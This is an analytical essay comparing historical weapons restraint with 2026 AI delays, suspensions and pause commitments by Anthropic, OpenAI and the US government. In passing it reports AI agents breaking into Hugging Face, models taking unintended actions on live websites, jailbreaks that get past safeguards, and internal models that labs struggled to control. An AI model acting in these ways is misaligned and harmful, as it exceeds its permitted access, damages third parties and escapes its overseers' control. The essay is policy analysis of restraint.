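### The Soviet programme grows after the ban

The US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections.

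The Soviet Union expanded its programme at about the same time. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but did secret weapons work. Scientists had persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce more effective weapons. Some officials also assumed that the Americans were secretly continuing theirs. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

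In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the leak and ordered an end to offensive work. Foreign inspectors never gained access to several of Russia's military biological laboratories, so doubts remain about whether the order was fully carried out.

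This history is a warning against trusting rivals, but it doesn't show that Nixon made a mistake. His decision didn't depend on Soviet honesty, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack and biological weapons added little. AI developers would be in a different position if a rival that kept working could gain a decisive advantage.

### What inspectors could find out

Making material for nuclear bombs takes large plants, which leave records and physical traces. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency compared the operating records of the country's enrichment plant with its remaining uranium. Officials had made this harder by destroying many of the weapons documents before admitting that the bombs existed. The agency looked into apparent discrepancies and reported in 1993 that it had found no sign that South Africa was hiding material.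 It was confident partly because the government gave it unusually open access and wanted to be believed.

Inspectors have done much worse when a government was hiding something. Iraq was a member of the treaty and had regular inspections throughout the 1980s, but inspectors mostly visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a large secret effort to enrich uranium. They uncovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. By early 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but they could not prove that nothing was hidden, and the US invaded.

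Even a cooperative state can hide some of its weapons. Libya's surrender of its nuclear equipment seems to have been genuine, but after Gaddafi's fall the new authorities found chemical weapons he had never declared.

Biological weapons work is far harder to check than nuclear work. A vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant, and staff can destroy a culture and later regrow it from a small sample. After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, even independent experts disagreed for years about the Soviet government's claim that contaminated meat was the cause. Researchers settled the question in the early 1990s by mapping where the victims had been on one day in April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military biological plant.

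A large AI training run would be hard to hide, as a uranium enrichment plant is, but a copy of a model's weights would be as easy to hide as a pathogen culture.

### Whether history forgets restraint

Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments hold back, partly because dangerous weapons that nobody built are less memorable than those that exist. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its backers gave it up because of cost, politics or risk. His examples include "death dust", radioactive material to be scattered over an enemy, which the US, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned although an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Another is a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to design.

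He is probably right that the count is too low. The public learned of South Africa's arsenal only after the government had dismantled it, and sealed archives may hold records of other such decisions. But secrecy also hides weapons programmes. Between 1975 and 1989, a researcher counting cases of restraint would have included the Soviet Union, which had promised to give up biological weapons but secretly kept developing them. Correcting the record could therefore add failures as well as successes.

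Forgotten ideas for weapons are also likely to be worse than remembered ones. For example, a 10-gigaton bomb would have been hard to deliver and had no obvious target that smaller bombs could not destroy. Adding such proposals to the list provides more cases, but makes the typical case less relevant to AI, which governments and companies badly want.

Some of Maas's other examples are less clear. He credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the US stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam and Laos in 1972, five years before states signed the treaty that banned it. The US abandoned Project West Ford, a plan to reflect radio signals off copper needles in orbit, only after it had launched the needles and shown that the idea worked. Communications satellites then made the project unnecessary.

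Maas claims only that this history should temper pessimism about restraint, and he warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Many abandoned technologies offered no profit until a long programme was complete, and a single institution often controlled the work. AI companies can sell each model while developing the next, and several of them are competing.

### Weak, early or redundant programmes

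Most nuclear reversals happened when stopping was relatively easy. Sweden had no bomb, Libya had few working centrifuges, and Argentina may never have wanted a weapon. The post-Soviet states had inherited their weapons. This seriously limits how well these cases apply to frontier AI projects, which are likely to be well funded and making rapid progress when the question of stopping them arises.

Egeland defines a hard case of disarmament by three conditions: the state gives up its entire arsenal, it has a large weapons industry with people who benefit from it, and its public culture values the weapons. No nuclear case meets all three. South Africa had the industry but kept the bomb secret, so it never developed the culture.

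He therefore looks outside the history of weapons, and suggests that Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 comes close to meeting all three. The trade was profitable, had powerful defenders and seemed normal to many people. Campaigners ended it through years of petitions and hostile debates in Parliament, while Britain was at war with France. This is encouraging for people who doubt that a profitable activity can be stopped. But opponents of a dangerous AI project have to persuade people about a disaster that has not happened, whereas the slave trade was a visible evil.

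### Fear of losing control

Fear that the weapon itself might get out of control was an important stated reason in only one of the cases described here, Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Even in that case, the weapons had little military value and the US had a substitute.

| Case | How far it got | What made stopping easier | Was fear of an accident or loss of control a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
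| Sweden | No bomb | Division at home, competing military spending | Not a main one |
| South Africa | Six bombs | Less danger, the chance to end its isolation | Mainly about who would inherit the bombs |
| Libya | A few working centrifuges | Sanctions relief, fear of attack | No |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Inherited warheads | Aid, recognition and security promises | Existing harm from accidents and tests mattered |
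| US biological weapons | A usable arsenal | Nuclear weapons as a substitute | Yes, among several reasons |

Public opposition in the post-Soviet states came partly from harm people had already suffered. The Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, and a mass movement there forced the test site to close in 1991. In Ukraine and Belarus, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many people against anything nuclear. Visible damage seems to have influenced governments more than warnings did, although gaining independence in 1991 was probably just as important.

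Accidents don't reliably lead states to give up these weapons. The Soviet Union continued its anthrax programme after the Sverdlovsk leak. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the US, it transferred production to a new, larger plant in Kazakhstan, which he was sent to run.

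## When AI developers and governments have held AI back

The record of restraint is much shorter for AI than for weapons, and most of it dates from 2026. Before then, holding AI back usually meant releasing a finished model late. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and propaganda. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy practices.

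The main cases of 2026 involved far more capable models.

| Case | Who acted, and by what authority | Reason | How long | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on Mythos | Anthropic, by choice | Unusual hacking ability | February to June | Launch of Fable, a public version with safeguards |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, under export control law | Warnings that users could get past the safeguards | 12 June to 1 July | Talks, a new filter and a promise to look for risks |
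| Restriction of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | Hacking ability | 26 June to 9 July | Government tests and meetings |
| Shutdown of a family of research models | OpenAI, by choice | The break-in at Hugging Face | From July | OpenAI's approval, case by case |
| No live internet in internal evaluations | Anthropic, by choice | Unintended actions on real websites | From October | Evidence that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |
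| Delay of the next pretraining run | Anthropic, by choice | Security and alignment below a new standard | November to January, or longer | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Pause on general releases | Anthropic, by choice | Weak filters against misuse | Open-ended | Better filters |
| Wait before research use | Anthropic, by choice | Fear of AI improving itself too fast | 14 days for each new frontier model | The calendar |

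### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had held back Mythos for months before the government became involved. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected companies, so they could repair their defences before anyone else had it. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. Anthropic's own staff could still use the model, so the delay slowed the company's sales more than its research.

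In June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and an updated Mythos 5 for a smaller group. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed an order requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all of them.

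The Commerce Department acted after Amazon and other companies warned it about jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood one possible jailbreak. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, so outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic was right. Anthropic later trained a filter to block the jailbreak, which suggests that the warning had some substance, though not necessarily enough to justify cutting off every customer.

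The government's motives are also hard to assess. In March the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting that label in court. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the order is unpublished.

Two days before the order, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). After the order, the company repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said they should do so through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

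The cost to Anthropic isn't public, but its accounts give an upper bound. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, so 19 days of total revenue would be roughly $2.4 billion. The real loss was probably a small fraction of that, because only two models went offline and Fable had been on sale for just a few days.

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that the department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and was withdrawing the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget. Fable became available to the public again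 on 1 July, while access to Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations.

### The restriction of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, including its most powerful version, Sol, on 26 June, the day Anthropic got part of its access back. At the government's request, OpenAI at first offered the new models to only about 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Officials approved each customer individually, The Next Web (2026) reported. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced hacking ability.

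According to Fortune (2026), the executive order made early access voluntary, and OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary too. AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* reports that the White House said the wider launch needed no formal approval. But according to Quartz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked about an approval process involving cabinet members, including Lutnick. Two weeks earlier, the same administration had taken a competitor's best models offline within hours, which made a request hard to refuse whether or not it was legally binding.

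The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, then ran more tests. OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after announcing them. It had complained throughout that the hold kept the best tools from developers and businesses, and it did not want the arrangement to become permanent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* notes that there were no binding standards for releasing such models, so it is unclear what Sol had to do to pass.

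Passing the tests did not guarantee how Sol would behave inside OpenAI. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on Sol, and their attack ended four days after the launch.

### What Anthropic has delayed

Altman said the July break-in also forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's incidents led to smaller stops. The company suspended hacking tests and, in October, live internet access for internal evaluations. It also paused some of the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and reward. Anthropic chose all of these measures itself and hasn't published what they cost.

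In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of one-off decisions by individual companies.

In its largest delay, Anthropic put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights better against theft. The delay did not follow an incident. The company disclosed it on 26 October in the risk section of its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares. The training run had not begun, so there was no partly trained model to shut down, although some headlines, including NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, called the delay a halt.

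Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and that the company was using the time to improve the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what people intend) as well as its security. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers, a partial version of the containment that scientists had called for in October. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei conceded that it would make up for some of the lost time.

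Outsiders can't easily check any of this. TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day the run starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. That is possible, but the prospectus is fairly good evidence that Anthropic postponed something, because a company can be sued for misleading investors.

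Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model to estimate how far the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Each week of delay would then postpone those capabilities by half a day or less. The estimate is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. By January, Anthropic's researchers will probably have found better methods than they had in November, so the run can make up some of the lost time.

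That estimate measures only one possible benefit. Amodei's stated purpose was to have better security and alignment by the time the new model exists, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if the model is barely delayed. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much either has improved.

**The wait before research use.** Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait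 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. By this measure, a 14-day rule would slow automation several times as much as the six-week delay, because it applies to each new model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calculates that if humans lost control of AI after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days. He also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any available delay, whatever its competitors do. The usual objection is that a less careful developer would then finish first. This is a weaker objection to lengthening the 14-day wait than to giving up altogether, since Anthropic could wait somewhat longer without dropping out of the race.

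The third measure in the essay is a pause in model launches until Anthropic has better filters against misuse (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had released its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the pause.

### Promises to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers stopped. Later that year they began to publish conditional promises instead. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety measures. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global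 catastrophe was imminent. In December OpenAI ruled out further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended its policy's exception from rogue states to any less cautious developer, reasoning that in that case it would add little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a comparable exception in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic's remaining commitment was to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

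In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. TechTrenches called it a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one competitor would always refuse.

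That criticism looked weaker in September, when Amodei published his first essay asking the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed within a day. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, records that Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dissented and that neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. But agreeing in principle is easy, and the prospectus Anthropic filed the next month still treated most forms of slowing down as something for the whole industry to do, according to the blogger Zvi's close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

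Amodei's November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it also makes a new promise of sorts, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did. The 2023 policy was flawed, but it did tie a pause to tests that other people could discuss.

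Competition has been the main reason for almost every revision. It is a real problem, because a company that stops alone may achieve little. But an exception for when a competitor is less careful will nearly always apply, because there is nearly always such a competitor.

No developer appears to have stopped a training run because a model crossed a capability threshold. When companies have reached thresholds, or could not rule out having reached them, they have added safeguards and carried on. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against weapons-related misuse. It did much the same in November 2026, after declaring that it had crossed its research threshold. OpenAI's pause in July did interrupt training, but the cause was a break-in.

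Anthropic's pretraining delay is closer to what the early policies described, because the company decided that its precautions weren't good enough for the next model and waited. But Anthropic raised the standard and judged that it had fallen short in the same decision, and it had already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Developers have therefore held back more in 2026 than in any earlier year, even though they now promise less.

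### The money at stake

In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments to buy or lease computing power, equipment and data centres. The largest shares go to Broadcom (about $161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

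Anthropic may not have to pay all of its $895.4 billion in AI commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that about $214 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, and that some payments extend to 2045. The company could not easily get out of the remaining amount, roughly $680 billion.

The next few years matter most for a decision to stop. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion in payments before December 2030. That averages about $107 billion a year. Revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow by more than half to cover these payments, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic expects such growth but needs new models to achieve it. Zvi reads the company's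 prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

A short delay is much easier to afford. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale raised another $81 billion. Six weeks' worth of that $70 billion is about $8 billion, but this overstates the cost of the pretraining delay because the chips need not have stood idle. Customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, and in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity to serve them. Chips that were not training a new model could have served some of those customers, which may have offset part of the delay's cost.

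The larger drawback of a delay is falling behind competitors. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that the six-week delay didn't alarm investors, but it doesn't show that they approved, because they had known about the delay since October and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

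If Anthropic instead ended frontier development, it could keep selling its existing models, but their value would fall as competitors released better ones, and it would still have to pay for chips. The company made most of these commitments recently. Its purchase commitments, excluding leases, grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion. Each new contract makes a later stop more expensive, even if nobody intends it to.

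### What the staff think

Many of the people who build these models are worried about them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, another of Zvi's posts, reproduces the July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand of them asked the US government for help pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked for the option to slow down later but did not call for anyone to do so yet.

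On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which described a widespread belief among staff at both companies that their most powerful internal models could not be released safely. Those models were far ahead of anything on sale, and the companies had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others thought training should stop. Employees were also discussing whether future frontier models should ever be released.

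OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe. Amodei's essay appeared six days later. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, so the delay was not a response to the article.

The letter is firmer evidence of what staff think because people signed it, but the signers asked for less. The Axios article relies on insiders' accounts, so it is hard to know how many people want training to stop. Still, these employees have seen the models, and many own shares that would lose value in a long pause. In their replies, neither company disputed that the problem was serious or offered to end a project.

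### Access, training runs and projects

Anthropic identified the main limit of the two government cases in its reply to Axios. The Commerce Department stopped people from using finished models, and OpenAI restricted access to Sol at the government's request. Both companies kept their model weights and could continue training and working on their next models. Taking a model off sale helps stop a customer from using it to hack a hospital, but it does little about dangers from the model itself or from research that uses it inside the company.

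The Fable order took effect within hours, on evidence that nobody outside the government and the companies could examine. It does not show that the government could stop a dangerous training run as easily. Anthropic lost a few weeks of sales from two models and could expect to resume selling them, so it had good reason to obey and negotiate. A company ordered to abandon its next model would have far more reason to resist, and nobody has tested what would happen.

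Anthropic's postponement of the run went further than a restriction on access, since it delayed a model that did not yet exist. But the company lost little that it could not recover. It kept its staff, chips and plan, and it chose a delay it could tolerate.

OpenAI came closest to ending a project when it shut down a whole family of models after the July break-in. It had unusually strong evidence, because its agents had already attacked another company. But it kept the models' weights. Most of the agents ran on a research model that was never meant for release, so OpenAI gave up no expected sales by shutting that model down.

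These are only the cases that became public. Companies may have abandoned dangerous work in secret, as South Africa did when it dismantled its bombs. They may also have continued such work after their own staff advised them to stop. Anthropic told investors about its delay a month before Amodei announced it publicly, and might not have disclosed it that early if it had not been selling shares.

Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether its security and alignment are good enough to start the run. A second delay would be better evidence of restraint than the first, because the company would be going beyond its planned six weeks, with competitors closer and chip payments still coming due.
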